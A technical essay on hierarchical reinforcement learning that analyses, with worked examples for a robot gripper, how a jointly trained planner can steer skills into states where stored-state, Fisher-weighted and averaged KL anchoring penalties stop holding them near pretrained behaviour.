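# How a jointly trained planner can weaken the penalties that keep low-level skills close to their pretraining

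## Planners, skills and the three penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each state. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the policy into levels that work on different timescales. In the two-level version, a high-level policy called the planner issues a command every few steps, and low-level policies called skills or primitives turn the current state and that command into actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares skills to subroutines in a computer program, which a programmer can call without rereading the code inside.

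Designers often train the skills first and add the planner later. Training both together on a new task can make the skills lose their pretrained behaviour, so designers add a penalty for departing from it. But as the planner learns, it changes the situations in which the skills have to work. The way designers compute the penalty determines whether it still keeps the skills close to their pretrained behaviour in those situations.

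### A robot arm that can push, grasp and lift

A planner for a robot arm over a table might choose among three skills: push, grasp and lift. Each command names a skill and gives a few numbers, such as where to place the gripper or how far to push. Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu (2021) built a similar system in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks*. Their grasp takes a gripper position and an angle and runs for at most 20 motor actions. Their push takes seven numbers: a starting point, an angle and a displacement. They point out that a grasp only makes sense near something graspable and a push only near something pushable, so a skill's value depends heavily on where the planner uses it.

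They wrote their primitives by hand, and the primitives' internals stay fixed while the planner learns. Suppose instead that one neural network produces all three skills. π(a | s, z) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s under command z, and μ(z | s) is the probability that the planner issues command z in state s. During pretraining, engineers record demonstrations of short pushes on blocks and thin tiles, and of grasps and lifts on blocks only, all near the middle of the table. They train the network to reproduce the recorded actions (behaviour cloning) and keep a frozen copy of the trained network, π₀, as the reference policy.

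The arm's new task is to put the tiles in a bin, but the gripper cannot get its fingers under a tile that lies flat. Joint fine-tuning, in which the planner and skills both keep learning from the new reward, may find a solution that was not in any demonstration. The planner selects a long push until the tile sticks out over the edge of the table, then a grasp on the overhanging part, then a lift.

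Many systems avoid joint fine-tuning. *HLO-AMP* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots that move objects, trains its low-level policy on human motion, freezes it, and only then trains the planner. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) also freezes the skills, and applies its penalty to the planner's choice among them. *Hierarchical Visual Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation in Densely Cluttered Scenes* (2023) freezes only some of its robot arm's skills. Pick and place stay fixed after cloning, while push and the planner continue to learn.

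But freezing the skills has drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where an unusual push and jiggle would have worked. In *Skill-Critic*, Hao, Weaver and colleagues (2023) argue that choosing well among fixed skills may not be enough, because the demonstrations may cover few situations or show poor technique. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a "coupling mismatch" between levels that train separately on a fixed dataset. *H^2MARL* (2026) similarly reports that a frozen controller gradually falls out of step with the planner above it. Since the controller is fixed, this drift must come from changes in the planner.

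### Why designers want the skills to stay put

The most obvious reason to keep a skill close to its pretraining is reuse. Other planners may call the same grasp for other tasks, and if a few days of work on tiles changes how the arm grasps blocks, each of those planners has a problem that its designers did not cause.

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that named skills could make an agent's behavior easier for people to read, since a sequence such as "push, grasp, lift" is much easier to follow than a stream of joint forces. But if fine-tuning has turned "push" into something closer to a throw, an observer who relies on the name to predict the agent's behavior will be misled.

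The stakes are highest when a skill's pretraining is meant to limit its behaviour. Suppose the engineers chose demonstrations in which the gripper never closes harder than it needs to, and they intend that limit to hold whatever the planner commands. The planner learns from the task reward, so if a harder grip drops fewer tiles, joint fine-tuning will move the skill towards a harder grip. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) handles this by writing safety constraints into the definition of each skill. The constraints must hold for as long as the skill runs, and the planner can only choose among skills that have them.

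A skill cloned from demonstrations may grip gently, but no written constraint requires it to. The gentle grip is encoded only in the network's weights, and further training can remove it without anyone deciding to. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will carry over to new tasks either. *SAFER* (2022) warns that methods which extract skills without modelling safety can inadvertently make unsafe behaviour likely on new tasks. The usual substitute for a written constraint is anchoring, which adds a penalty to the training objective to hold a skill near its reference policy. Its reliability therefore matters much more than it would if the only aim were to speed up learning.

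### How a planner changes what a skill meets

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines a policy's visitation distribution as the average of its state distributions at each of T steps. If an arm acts for 50,000 steps and a tile overhangs the edge in 5,000 of them, states with an overhanging tile make up a tenth of the arm's visitation distribution. A common variant, set out in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives later steps less weight.

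For a skill the relevant input is the pair of state and command, so the distribution becomes

d(s, z) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s, zₜ = z).

Ross and colleagues studied a single policy that learns by imitation. Cloning trains the policy on the states an expert visits, but its own mistakes then take it to states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. In a hierarchy, the grasp skill can encounter unfamiliar states even if it reproduces its pretrained behavior perfectly, because the planner can start calling it in different situations.

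Hao and colleagues formalize this by treating the skill's training as a separate decision problem whose state is the pair (s, z). The physics of the world turns s and the action a into a new state s′, and a rule sets the next command. While a skill is running, the rule copies the old command. The planner supplies the first command and a new one each time a skill ends. The planner is therefore part of the environment in the skill's learning problem, and retraining the planner changes that environment.

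This happens in two ways, and both occur in the tile task. The planner can give a new command in a familiar state, as when it calls for a 40-centimetre push on a tile in the middle of the table, although the demonstrations contained only short pushes. It can also give a familiar command in a new state, as when it calls for an ordinary grasp once the tile hangs over the edge. A new command usually leads to new states within a second or two.

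A standard measure separates them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

It is zero when the two agree and grows as p puts weight where q has little; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Applied to the visitation distributions before and after the planner changes, it splits into a sum:

KL(d_new(s, z) ‖ d_old(s, z)) = KL(d_new(s) ‖ d_old(s)) + E[ KL(d_new(z | s) ‖ d_old(z | s)) ],

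where E is an average over the states the new agent visits. The first term on the right captures new states and the second captures new commands in a given state. Neither can be negative, so a skill that reads both state and command meets at least as large a shift as one that reads the state alone. Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version: giving a network more input variables can only enlarge the shift it encounters between old and new tasks.

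The part of this change that comes from the planner is the planner-induced shift. The skill's own learning also moves the distribution, and the two effects are hard to separate in joint fine-tuning. Coverage, the share of pretraining data that falls on the states and commands now being visited, is a cruder measure but easier to use. If 200 of 100,000 recorded grasping steps were near the table edge, and the planner now calls grasp only there, coverage is 0.2%. The shift is a hazard for someone who relies on a penalty to preserve a grip limit, but some designers want it. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trains both levels together partly because better strategies bring the agent into situations that require new skills, and *HERAKLES* (2025) deliberately trains its low-level policy on the states that high-level decisions produce.

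### Three ways to anchor a skill

In each case the designer trains the agent to maximise expected reward minus λ times a penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives all three penalties for single policies. The versions below add the command z to the input.

**The stored-state penalty.** Before fine-tuning starts, the designer collects a buffer B of states and commands from pretraining, together with the outputs of the reference policy on them. During fine-tuning the penalty is

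E over (s, z) in B of KL( π₀(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s, z) ).

This penalty measures how much the skill's current behaviour differs from its pretrained behaviour, averaged over the old situations. It is behaviour cloning again, with the pretrained skill as the demonstrator.

**The visited-state penalty.** The formula is nearly the same, and only the source of the states and commands differs:

E over (s, z) from d(μ, π) of KL( π₀(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s, z) ),

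where d(μ, π) is the visitation distribution of the current planner and the current skills. The designer runs the agent, feeds each state and command it meets to the frozen reference policy as well, and charges the skill for the difference. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this scheme to train a new "student" agent with help from an older "teacher". They write it with cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity the student cannot affect. They also intend λ to fall to zero in the end, so that the student can outgrow the teacher. A designer who wants a limit to last would have to keep it above zero.

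The size of the penalty depends on the order of the two policies inside the divergence. Suppose the reference closes the gripper gently with probability 0.99 and hard with probability 0.01, and the fine-tuned skill does each half the time. With the reference first, as in Wołczyk and colleagues' formula, the divergence is about 0.64 nats. With the new skill first, as in Salter and colleagues' formula, it is about 1.61 nats, because that order heavily penalizes actions the reference almost never takes. The second order therefore looks better for preserving a limit.

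Salter and colleagues also subtract the divergence from the reward at every step of a trajectory, whereas Schmitt and colleagues add it as a separate loss at each sampled state. Subtracting it from the reward means that a decision leading to large divergences later lowers the total reward that follows it. A planner trained on that total therefore has some incentive to avoid states where the divergence is large.

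In either version, the planner's choices determine the weights in the average. If the planner stops calling lift, the penalty no longer covers lift. Because the three skills share one network, training on push and grasp can then change lift without penalty.

**The Fisher-weighted penalty.** This one looks at the weights of the network and leaves its outputs alone:

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ₀ᵢ is its value after pretraining, and Fᵢ measures how strongly that weight affected the outputs. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known form, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), so that one network could learn several tasks in sequence without losing the earlier ones. The paper compares the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that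 mattered more to the old task.

The stiffness Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. For a state and command from pretraining and an action drawn from the pretrained skill, the slope is the rate at which the action's log-probability changes with weight i. Fᵢ is the square of this slope, averaged over actions and over the pretraining data. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) lists five methods programmers use to compute or approximate Fᵢ. They differ in how many old examples they use and how they treat the outputs, but all average over old data and take the slopes at the old weights.

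The Fisher-weighted penalty used in EWC is roughly a compressed form of the stored-state penalty. For small changes in the weights, the average KL divergence on the pretraining data is approximately a quadratic function of those changes, with the Fisher matrix as its coefficients. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, which drops the interactions between weights. Its practical advantage is that the designer can discard the pretraining data after computing the diagonal.

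| Penalty | States and commands in the average | When the average becomes fixed | What it measures in new states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-state | A buffer drawn from pretraining | Before fine-tuning starts | Nothing |
| Visited-state | Whatever the current planner and skills visit | Never; it changes with each batch of experience | Distance from a reference policy that did not train there |
| Fisher-weighted | Pretraining data, at the pretrained weights | Once, at the switch to the new task | Nothing |

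For the arm at the table edge, "little constraint" can therefore mean two different things. The stored-state and Fisher-weighted penalties are never calculated on overhanging tiles. Either may still restrain the skill there indirectly, because the weights that produce a gentle grip on blocks probably also affect the grip on tiles. How much restraint carries over depends on the network, and the hand calculation in the next section shows how little it can be. If either penalty is near zero, the designer can conclude that the arm still handles blocks in the middle of the table as it used to, but its grip at the edge could have changed completely.

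The visited-state penalty does include the overhanging tile, and a large λ can keep the skill very close to π₀ there. But π₀ was never trained on a tile at the edge. It still returns a distribution over actions, as a neural network does for any input, and that distribution may extend the demonstrations sensibly or may drive the gripper into the table top. The penalty is computed the same way in both cases, so raising λ ties the skill more closely to π₀ whether or not its actions are sensible.

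## A two-weight skill worked by hand

Suppose the grasp skill has only one decision to make: whether to close the gripper gently or hard. It reads two features. The first, x₁, is 1 whenever an object is between the fingers. The second, x₂, is 1 if that object overhangs the edge of the table and 0 if it does not. The probability of a gentle grip is

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

After pretraining, the weights (w₁, w₂) are (2, 0). Every demonstration took place near the middle of the table, so every pretraining state has features (1, 0). In those states, the skill grips gently with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

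### One change, three penalties

The planner now learns to slide tiles over the edge, which brings the skill into states with features (1, 1). At first the skill behaves there as it did before, because w₂ is zero. But a hard grip drops fewer tiles, so training moves w₂ to −5. The weighted sum at the edge is now 2 − 5 = −3, and the probability of a gentle grip there falls from 0.88 to 0.05, while in the middle of the table it stays at 0.88.

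The stored-state penalty compares the skill with its reference policy on states with features (1, 0). The second feature is zero, so the second weight, w₂, has no effect there. The two policies therefore give identical probabilities, and the penalty is zero for any value of w₂, even −50.

The Fisher-weighted penalty needs one entry per weight. Write p for the probability of a gentle grip. The log-probability of a gentle grip changes with wᵢ at the rate (1 − p)xᵢ, and that of a hard grip at the rate −p xᵢ. Squaring these and averaging over the skill's own actions gives

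Fᵢ = average of p(1 − p)xᵢ² over the pretraining states.

F₁ = 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.105, and F₂ = 0 because x₂ was always 0. The penalty is ½(0.105 × 0² + 0 × 5²) = 0. The full Fisher matrix would also give a penalty of 0, because its off-diagonal entry contains the product x₁x₂, which was always 0 too.

A visited-state penalty comes out very differently. With the new skill first in the divergence, each visit to the edge costs

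0.047 ln(0.047 / 0.881) + 0.953 ln(0.953 / 0.119) ≈ 1.84 nats.

Whether that is enough to prevent the change depends on the reward. At a penalty coefficient λ of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.18 units of reward per visit. If a hard grip at the edge yields half a unit more reward than a gentle one, raising its probability from 0.12 to 0.95 gains about 0.42 units, more than twice the penalty. The policy that maximises reward minus λ times the divergence is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ) and then rescaled. Here that lowers the weighted sum by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so −5 is the best value of w₂ under this penalty. With λ at 1, the sum would fall by only 0.5, and the skill would still grip gently 82% of the time.

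The reference policy in this calculation also depends on the starting value of w₂, which cloning never adjusted because its slope was zero on every demonstration. If w₂ had started at −4, the same demonstrations would have produced a reference that grips gently at the edge with probability 0.12. The visited-state penalty would then pull the skill towards a hard grip.

### One demonstration in a hundred, and a general bound

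Suppose instead that 1% of the demonstrations had an overhanging tile, and that pretraining still ended at (2, 0). The second Fisher entry is now 0.01 × 0.105 ≈ 0.00105, so the Fisher penalty for moving w₂ to −5 is ½ × 0.00105 × 25 ≈ 0.013. The stored-state penalty puts the reference first in the divergence, which gives 2.33 nats at the edge. Averaged over a buffer with 1% of its states at the edge, the penalty is 0.023.

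Both penalties now work in principle, but they are very weak. If the planner always uses the edge, moving w₂ to −5 gains 0.42 per visit. The stored-state coefficient would have to be about 18 to cancel that gain, and the Fisher-weighted coefficient about 32. Coefficients that large would make it very hard for the skill to learn anything new in the middle of the table.

How bad can it get in general? Let x stand for a state and command together, and let D(x) be the divergence between the fine-tuned skill and its reference at x, in either order. Let d_old and d_new be the visitation distributions of the pretraining data and of the current agent, and let C be the largest value of d_new(x)/d_old(x). Then

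E_new[D] = Σₓ d_new(x) D(x) = Σₓ (d_new(x)/d_old(x)) d_old(x) D(x) ≤ C · E_old[D].

The last step holds because D is never negative, so replacing every ratio with the largest one cannot lower the sum. In the 1% case, C is 100 and the bound is 100 × 0.023 ≈ 2.3 nats, which matches the actual divergence at the edge. If 200 of 100,000 recorded grasping steps were near the edge and the planner now grasps only there, C is at least 500. To guarantee an average divergence of at most 0.1 nats at the edge, the designer would have to keep the buffer average below 0.0002 nats.

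Researchers who train agents from fixed datasets use the same ratio, taken over states and actions. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) calls the smallest upper bound on this ratio the single-policy concentrability coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the coefficient as the maximum density ratio between a target policy's visits and the data. The maximum can be pessimistic because one rare state can determine it.

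If the agent visits a state that pretraining never contained, the ratio there has a zero denominator and C is infinite. The bound then places no limit on the divergence on new data, even when the divergence on old data is exactly zero, as in the original example, where E_old[D] is 0 and E_new[D] is 2.33. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a corresponding result for learning from fixed data. When the best policy's coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data.

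Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in language models in *The Importance of Online Data*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, and its formula includes a reference policy that the model is meant to stay close to. They proved that when the dataset covers only some of the possible answers, the trained model can still end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Methods that sample fresh answers during training can control the divergence directly. In their setting, the distribution of prompts stays fixed and only the answers change. In a hierarchy, the planner also changes the skill's inputs, so the fixed-data problem should be at least as serious there.

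Penalising the planner's drift as well does not guarantee a small C, because a small average divergence does not imply a small ratio. Song and colleagues note that for a policy within ε nats of its reference, the ratio for an action it takes with probability q can be as large as e^(ε/q). So a planner that has moved by only 0.1 nats, and issues some command 1% of the time, may be issuing that command more than 20,000 times as often as before.

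### When old and new states share weights

A reader could object that the example is rigged because the edge has its own weight. Without that weight, the gripper can't sense the edge, and w₁ alone determines how hard it closes. To make gentle grips as rare at the edge as in the original example, training must move w₁ from 2 to −3, which changes the grip on blocks by the same amount. The stored-state penalty is then 2.33 nats, and the Fisher-weighted penalty is ½ × 0.105 × 25 ≈ 1.31 nats.

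| Case | Stored-state penalty | Fisher-weighted penalty | Visited-state penalty at the edge, new skill first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weight, no demonstrations at the edge | 0 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Separate weight, 1% of demonstrations at the edge | 0.023 | 0.013 | 1.84 |
| One weight for both places | 2.33 | 1.31 | 1.84 |

Penalties on old data can restrain behaviour in new states that share weights with the old ones, but sharing a weight is not always enough. In the two-weight skill, the old and new states share w₁, and reward gradients from the edge push on both weights equally because both features are 1 there. Without any penalty, training that lowers the sum by 5 takes 2.5 from each weight and ends at (−0.5, −2.5). The probability of a gentle grip on blocks falls to 0.38, where the stored-state penalty would be 0.55 nats and the Fisher-weighted one 0.33. Either penalty, if added, pushes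 w₁ back towards 2, while the reward pushes w₂ further down to compensate. The skill can then settle at (2, −5), where both penalties are zero. This preserves the original grip on blocks but leaves the grip at the edge as hard as it was without a penalty.

For a skill of this form, fixing its behaviour on the old data also fixes its behaviour in a new state exactly when the new state's features are a weighted sum of feature vectors in the old data. Otherwise, some change to the weights can alter the new behaviour and leave the old unchanged. Being close to the old data helps mainly by slowing that change. If the second feature at the edge were 0.1 instead of 1, gradient steps with w₁ held at 2 would still drive the sum to −3, by taking w₂ to −50. They would need about a hundred times as many steps, so a short fine-tuning run might never get there.

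Neural networks fall between the one-weight and two-weight skills. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on images of digits and on the same images with some pixels shuffled, then compared the tasks' Fisher matrices to measure how much they relied on the same weights. When they shuffled only an 8-by-8 square, the two tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network, but when they shuffled a 26-by-26 square, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers and still shared those near the output. For a camera-based skill, a tile at the edge is probably more like the small shuffle, though that's a guess. A new command given as an unfamiliar input vector could be more like the large one.

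Shared weights can also make new learning damage old behaviour. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a policy almost as small as this one, with two contexts, a separate weight for each and a third weight common to both. The common weight enters the two contexts with opposite signs, so learning in one works against the other, and the cosine similarity of the two gradients is −½ at every setting of the weights. In this case, a penalty on old data can measure the damage.

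Another way to restrain the unused weight is to set a minimum value for every Fisher entry. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns tasks one after another, raises every entry below 0.00001 to that value and multiplies the whole penalty by 10,000. A weight that had no effect on the old tasks therefore still adds a penalty of 0.1 times the square of its movement. Moving w₂ by 5 would add 2.5 in the units of that system's loss, while plain EWC would add nothing. The minimum penalizes changes that improve the grip at the edge as well as changes that ruin it, and setting it too high makes everything hard to learn. The extreme version treats all weights as equally important, and *Continual World* reports that this reduces forgetting but often substantially impairs new learning. *Fishers for Free* (2025), which tests a substitute for the Fisher that takes little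 compute, found that equal weighting did significantly worse than either the Fisher or the substitute.

### How programmers compute the Fisher, and when it vanishes

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, Aich (2021) derives EWC's formula step by step. The derivation starts with the probability of the weights given the old data and approximates its logarithm with a second-order Taylor expansion around the peak. The first-order term drops out because the slope at a peak is zero, and the remaining curvature becomes the Fisher matrix. On this reading, F₂ = 0 is correct because the demonstrations contain no information about w₂. The designer's only mistake is concluding that w₂ can safely change.

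Other zeros are misleading even about the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single Atari game, then added noise only to weights whose Fisher values implied they had no effect. In theory the score should not have changed, but it fell about as much as it did under noise scaled to the inverse of the Fisher, which is roughly the kind of change EWC permits. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

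Such errors can arise when a skill gives almost all its probability to one action. If pretraining of the earlier single-weight skill had ended at w₁ = 10, the skill would grip gently with probability 0.99995, and p(1 − p) would be about 0.00005, some 2,300 times smaller than before. If training then moved w₁ to −3, the Fisher-weighted penalty would be about 0.004, while the true divergence on the pretraining states would be 3.05 nats, roughly 800 times as much. Coverage is complete here, and a stored-state penalty would work well. The Fisher-weighted penalty fails because it uses only the slope of the logistic curve at 10, where the curve is almost flat, and the curve is steep further down.

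This effect reverses for many robot skills. A skill with continuous actions usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and the formula that *Continual World* derives divides the slope of the mean by the standard deviation before squaring it. A skill with less randomness therefore gets larger Fisher entries. For example, cutting the standard deviation from 0.089 to 0.03 multiplies that part of the entry by almost nine. A designer has to know the skill's output type to guess whether confidence will loosen or tighten the penalty. With either type, the penalty doesn't protect a weight that had no effect on the old data, because its slope is zero.

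The method of calculation matters as well. van de Ven compares five:

- The exact method uses every pretraining example and every possible output, as in the calculation above, and gives F₁ = 0.105.
- A cheaper version does the same on a random subset of examples.
- A third method draws one output per example from the network. Each draw in the gripper example contributes either 0.014 or 0.776, and the average over many draws is still 0.105.
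- The "empirical Fisher" uses the recorded output. If the demonstrators gripped hard 12% of the time, the result is again 0.105. If they always gripped gently and training merely stopped at 0.88, it is 0.014, about seven times too small.
- The batched version adds up the slopes of many examples and squares the total, so that positive and negative slopes cancel first. van de Ven suspects that this is the commonest method in practice, because standard software makes it convenient.

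On a sequence of five small image-classification tasks from CIFAR-10, the exact method reached 84.9% accuracy and the subset version 84.6%. The other three reached between 83.3% and 83.8%, and training without a penalty reached 69.5%. On an easier sequence of handwritten digits, all five methods did about equally well, but the batched version needed a coefficient λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. A designer who copies λ from another paper can therefore end up with almost no penalty, even though both implementations are called EWC.

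Several recent papers report similar problems. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) found that when it computed the Fisher after training had converged, the EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss and had no effect. It fixed this by computing the Fisher at the tenth pass through the data, before the gradients had become small. Its formula squares the gradient of a whole batch, so cancellation between examples may have made the penalty even smaller.

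Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace the vanishing to confident, correct predictions, where the gap between the predicted probability and the recorded label is close to zero. They flip the sign of the network's raw outputs when computing importance, which makes confident predictions count heavily. In one sequence of image-classification tasks, this raised final accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9%. Part of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, because they built their experiments on PyCIL, a software library that van de Ven names among those using the batched method.

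Wiest (2026) gives a more general account in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. With the empirical Fisher, an example that the model gets right with probability 1 − ε adds to the weights' importance in proportion to ε², so mistakes contribute far more than well-learned examples. In a small test network with 5% of the labels deliberately flipped, the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance. A few bad demonstrations could likewise determine which of a skill's weights get protected.

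Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient. It beat ordinary EWC by 2.0 percentage points on held-out image data and made no clear difference on a language benchmark. In Wiest's comparisons, Liu and Chang's method did slightly worse than ordinary EWC on one image benchmark (56.9% against 59.8%), no better on language, and much better on image segmentation. The problem is real, but how much it matters seems to depend heavily on the task and the code. Neither paper tests its correction on a policy that acts and collects its own data.

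Neither correction fixes the gripper either. In the 1% case, Wiest's method would raise the second entry from about 0.001 to 0.01. But with no demonstrations at the edge, x₂ is always zero, so no rescaling of outputs can produce a nonzero slope. Wiest also acknowledges that a single stored average can hide sensitivity that appears only on some inputs.

### A feedback argument

So far, the planner has gone to the edge for reasons unrelated to the weak penalty. The following reasoning, which is not an experimental finding, suggests that a weak penalty could itself draw the planner there.

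1. The planner starts with two equally good ways to pick up a tile. One uses familiar states in the middle of the table (say the tile rests on a block) and the other uses the edge. In both, a hard grip earns 0.5 more than a gentle one. The skill grips hard 12% of the time in either place, so each route earns about 0.06 from it.
2. Joint fine-tuning begins, with a stored-state penalty at λ = 1 and no demonstrations at the edge. In the middle of the table the penalty opposes the reward. Even if the arm worked only there, the best compromise would be a gentle grip with probability 0.80, which earns 0.10.
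3. At the edge nothing opposes the reward. Once w₂ reaches −5, that route earns 0.48.
4. The planner learns from the same reward, so it now prefers the edge by 0.38 per grasp and goes there more often.
5. More visits mean more training data from the edge, and the skill changes further in the states where the penalty does not apply. Meanwhile the largest ratio of new to old visits goes up, and the bound gets looser.

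The argument depends most on its third step, which assumes that the skill can change at the edge without changing in the middle. The one-weight skill shows how that assumption can fail. The argument also requires that the skill can still improve at the edge, and that the planner tries the edge often enough to detect the improvement. If the pretrained grip is already the best one there, or if pushing tiles that far takes too long, the planner gains nothing by shifting toward the edge.

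The effect also applies only to penalties computed on old data. A penalty computed on visited states is the same for the same change on either route, so neither route gains an advantage from being unfamiliar. The pull toward the unfamiliar route is even weaker if the divergence is also subtracted from the planner's reward. Tuning the penalty to meet an average divergence target would remove some of this protection, because small divergences elsewhere can offset a large one at the edge.

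The closest support comes from Schaul and colleagues, who studied how agents shape their own training data. In their two-context policy, the expected update in a context is proportional to J(1 − J), where J is the probability of acting correctly there, so the agent learns almost nothing in a context where it nearly always fails. Once the agent does better in one context, it tends to stay better there until it has mastered that context. This causes long stalls, which disappear if each context has its own weights or if the training signal doesn't depend on the agent's actions. But both contexts count equally and no planner chooses between them, so their study doesn't test the fourth step. A designer could test it by logging coverage and divergence for each command during joint fine-tuning. If the argument is right, the planner should shift towards the commands with the least coverage after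 the skill has begun to change under them, and it should shift less when the skill is frozen.

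## Skill-Critic and APES: hierarchies trained with a KL penalty

Hao and colleagues' Skill-Critic algorithm closely resembles the system in the feedback argument. Its planner and skills learn from the same reward at the same time, and a KL penalty is meant to keep each close to what it learned from demonstrations. Both are visited-state penalties, so they also apply in any unfamiliar states the agent reaches. But the skills' penalty limits only their average departure from a reference policy, and that policy is equally confident in every state.

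### How Skill-Critic trains both levels

Hao and colleagues first cut recorded demonstrations into sequences of ten actions. A variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses its input and the other reconstructs it, learns to represent each sequence as ten numbers, which form the command z. The reconstructing network takes z and the current state and returns one action at a time, so it can already serve as a skill. A third network learns from the demonstrations which commands are likely in a given state, and it becomes the planner's reference policy.

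Because the reconstructing network is trained to minimise squared error, it outputs a single estimate for each action. A KL divergence requires a distribution, so Hao and colleagues centre a Gaussian on that estimate, with a spread σ that they choose by hand, and use it as the skill's reference policy.

Reinforcement learning then trains both levels. The planner maximises reward minus α_z times its KL divergence from its reference, with the penalty applied once per command. The skill maximises reward minus α_a times its KL divergence from its own reference, with the penalty applied at every step. Both divergences have the form KL(new policy ‖ reference). The planner's objective comes from SPiRL, an earlier system that keeps the skills frozen.

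In the maze experiments, the planner trains alone for the first million steps, a warm-up that Hao and colleagues found critical. Without it, the skills could move too far from the demonstrations before the agent found the goal, and the agent might then never find it. The warm-up was unnecessary in a racing task.

Each penalty applies only to its own level. The planner's objective includes the task reward and the planner's own divergence, but not the skill's divergence. If a command leads to states where the skill departs from its reference by hundreds of nats, that departure does not lower the planner's objective. Skill-Critic therefore lacks an incentive that could keep the planner away from such states.

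The skill's objective, as written, penalizes the skill's divergence at all future steps, but the practical algorithm penalizes it only until the end of the current ten-step command. When a command ends, the algorithm replaces the skill's estimate of future value with the planner's, which omits the skill's divergence.

When Hao and colleagues instead let the skill estimate its own future value throughout, returns in the maze quickly fell to zero. They suspect that discounting was the cause. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its value. The planner discounts once every ten steps, so for the planner the same reward keeps 0.37 of its value.

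### What an average target permits

The designer sets α_a indirectly, by picking a target for the average skill divergence. The algorithm raises α_a when the average is above the target and lowers it when the average is below. The same α_a applies in every state. Hao and colleagues set the target at 80 nats for both the mazes and the racing task.

Suppose 5% of the sampled experience comes from states that the demonstrations never covered, and the skill has not changed anywhere else. The average divergence is then 0.05 times the divergence in the new states, so the divergence in those states can reach 80 / 0.05 = 1,600 nats, twenty times the target, before α_a starts to rise.

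For two Gaussians with the same spread σ, the divergence is

KL = |Δ|² / (2σ²),

where Δ is the shift in the mean action. In the mazes an action is a velocity with two components, each between −1 and 1, and σ is about 0.05. So 80 nats corresponds to a shift of 0.63, and 1,600 nats to a shift of 2.82. The distance from one corner of the action range to the opposite corner is 2.83. The target would thus let the skill completely reverse its motion in every new state. (This ignores the function that squashes the network's outputs into the range, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

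Whether training uses the allowance this way depends on the reward. If reward rises with slope g as the action moves in some direction, the best shift under the penalty is gσ²/α_a, and its divergence is g²σ²/(2α_a²), which grows with the square of the slope. If the slope in the new states is ten times the slope elsewhere, their divergence is a hundred times as large, and at a 5% share it is about 17 times the target.

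This is useful for adaptation, because the skill changes most where change increases reward the most. But it works against a designer who wants to preserve a grip limit. A hard grip increases reward at the table edge, so the averaged KL penalty leaves the most room for a hard grip there.

New states may also make up a small share of the average that controls α_a long after the planner has moved to them. The algorithm learns from a buffer of past experience, which holds 500,000 steps for the maze skills and a million for the racing skills. If the planner has spent its last 25,000 steps entirely in new states, those states make up 5% of a full maze buffer, and they have the same 5% weight in the average if updates sample the buffer evenly.

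Hao and colleagues give the target for the average skill divergence but not the divergence their skills reached, either overall or separately inside and outside the demonstration data. No published study of a jointly trained hierarchy appears to measure divergence separately inside and outside that data. The maze would be a convenient place to start, since the new maze has diagonal tunnels and the demonstrations contain no diagonal movement. Someone could average the divergence separately over steps in the tunnels and steps in ordinary corridors.

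### Diagonal tunnels and a racing corner

The maze demonstrations are 85,000 trajectories through small random mazes, produced by a program that could move only up, down, left and right. The agent then gets up to 2,000 steps in a larger maze with diagonal tunnels and earns a point for every step it spends near the goal. A second task uses a wide, curving tunnel where a fast route needs smooth turns.

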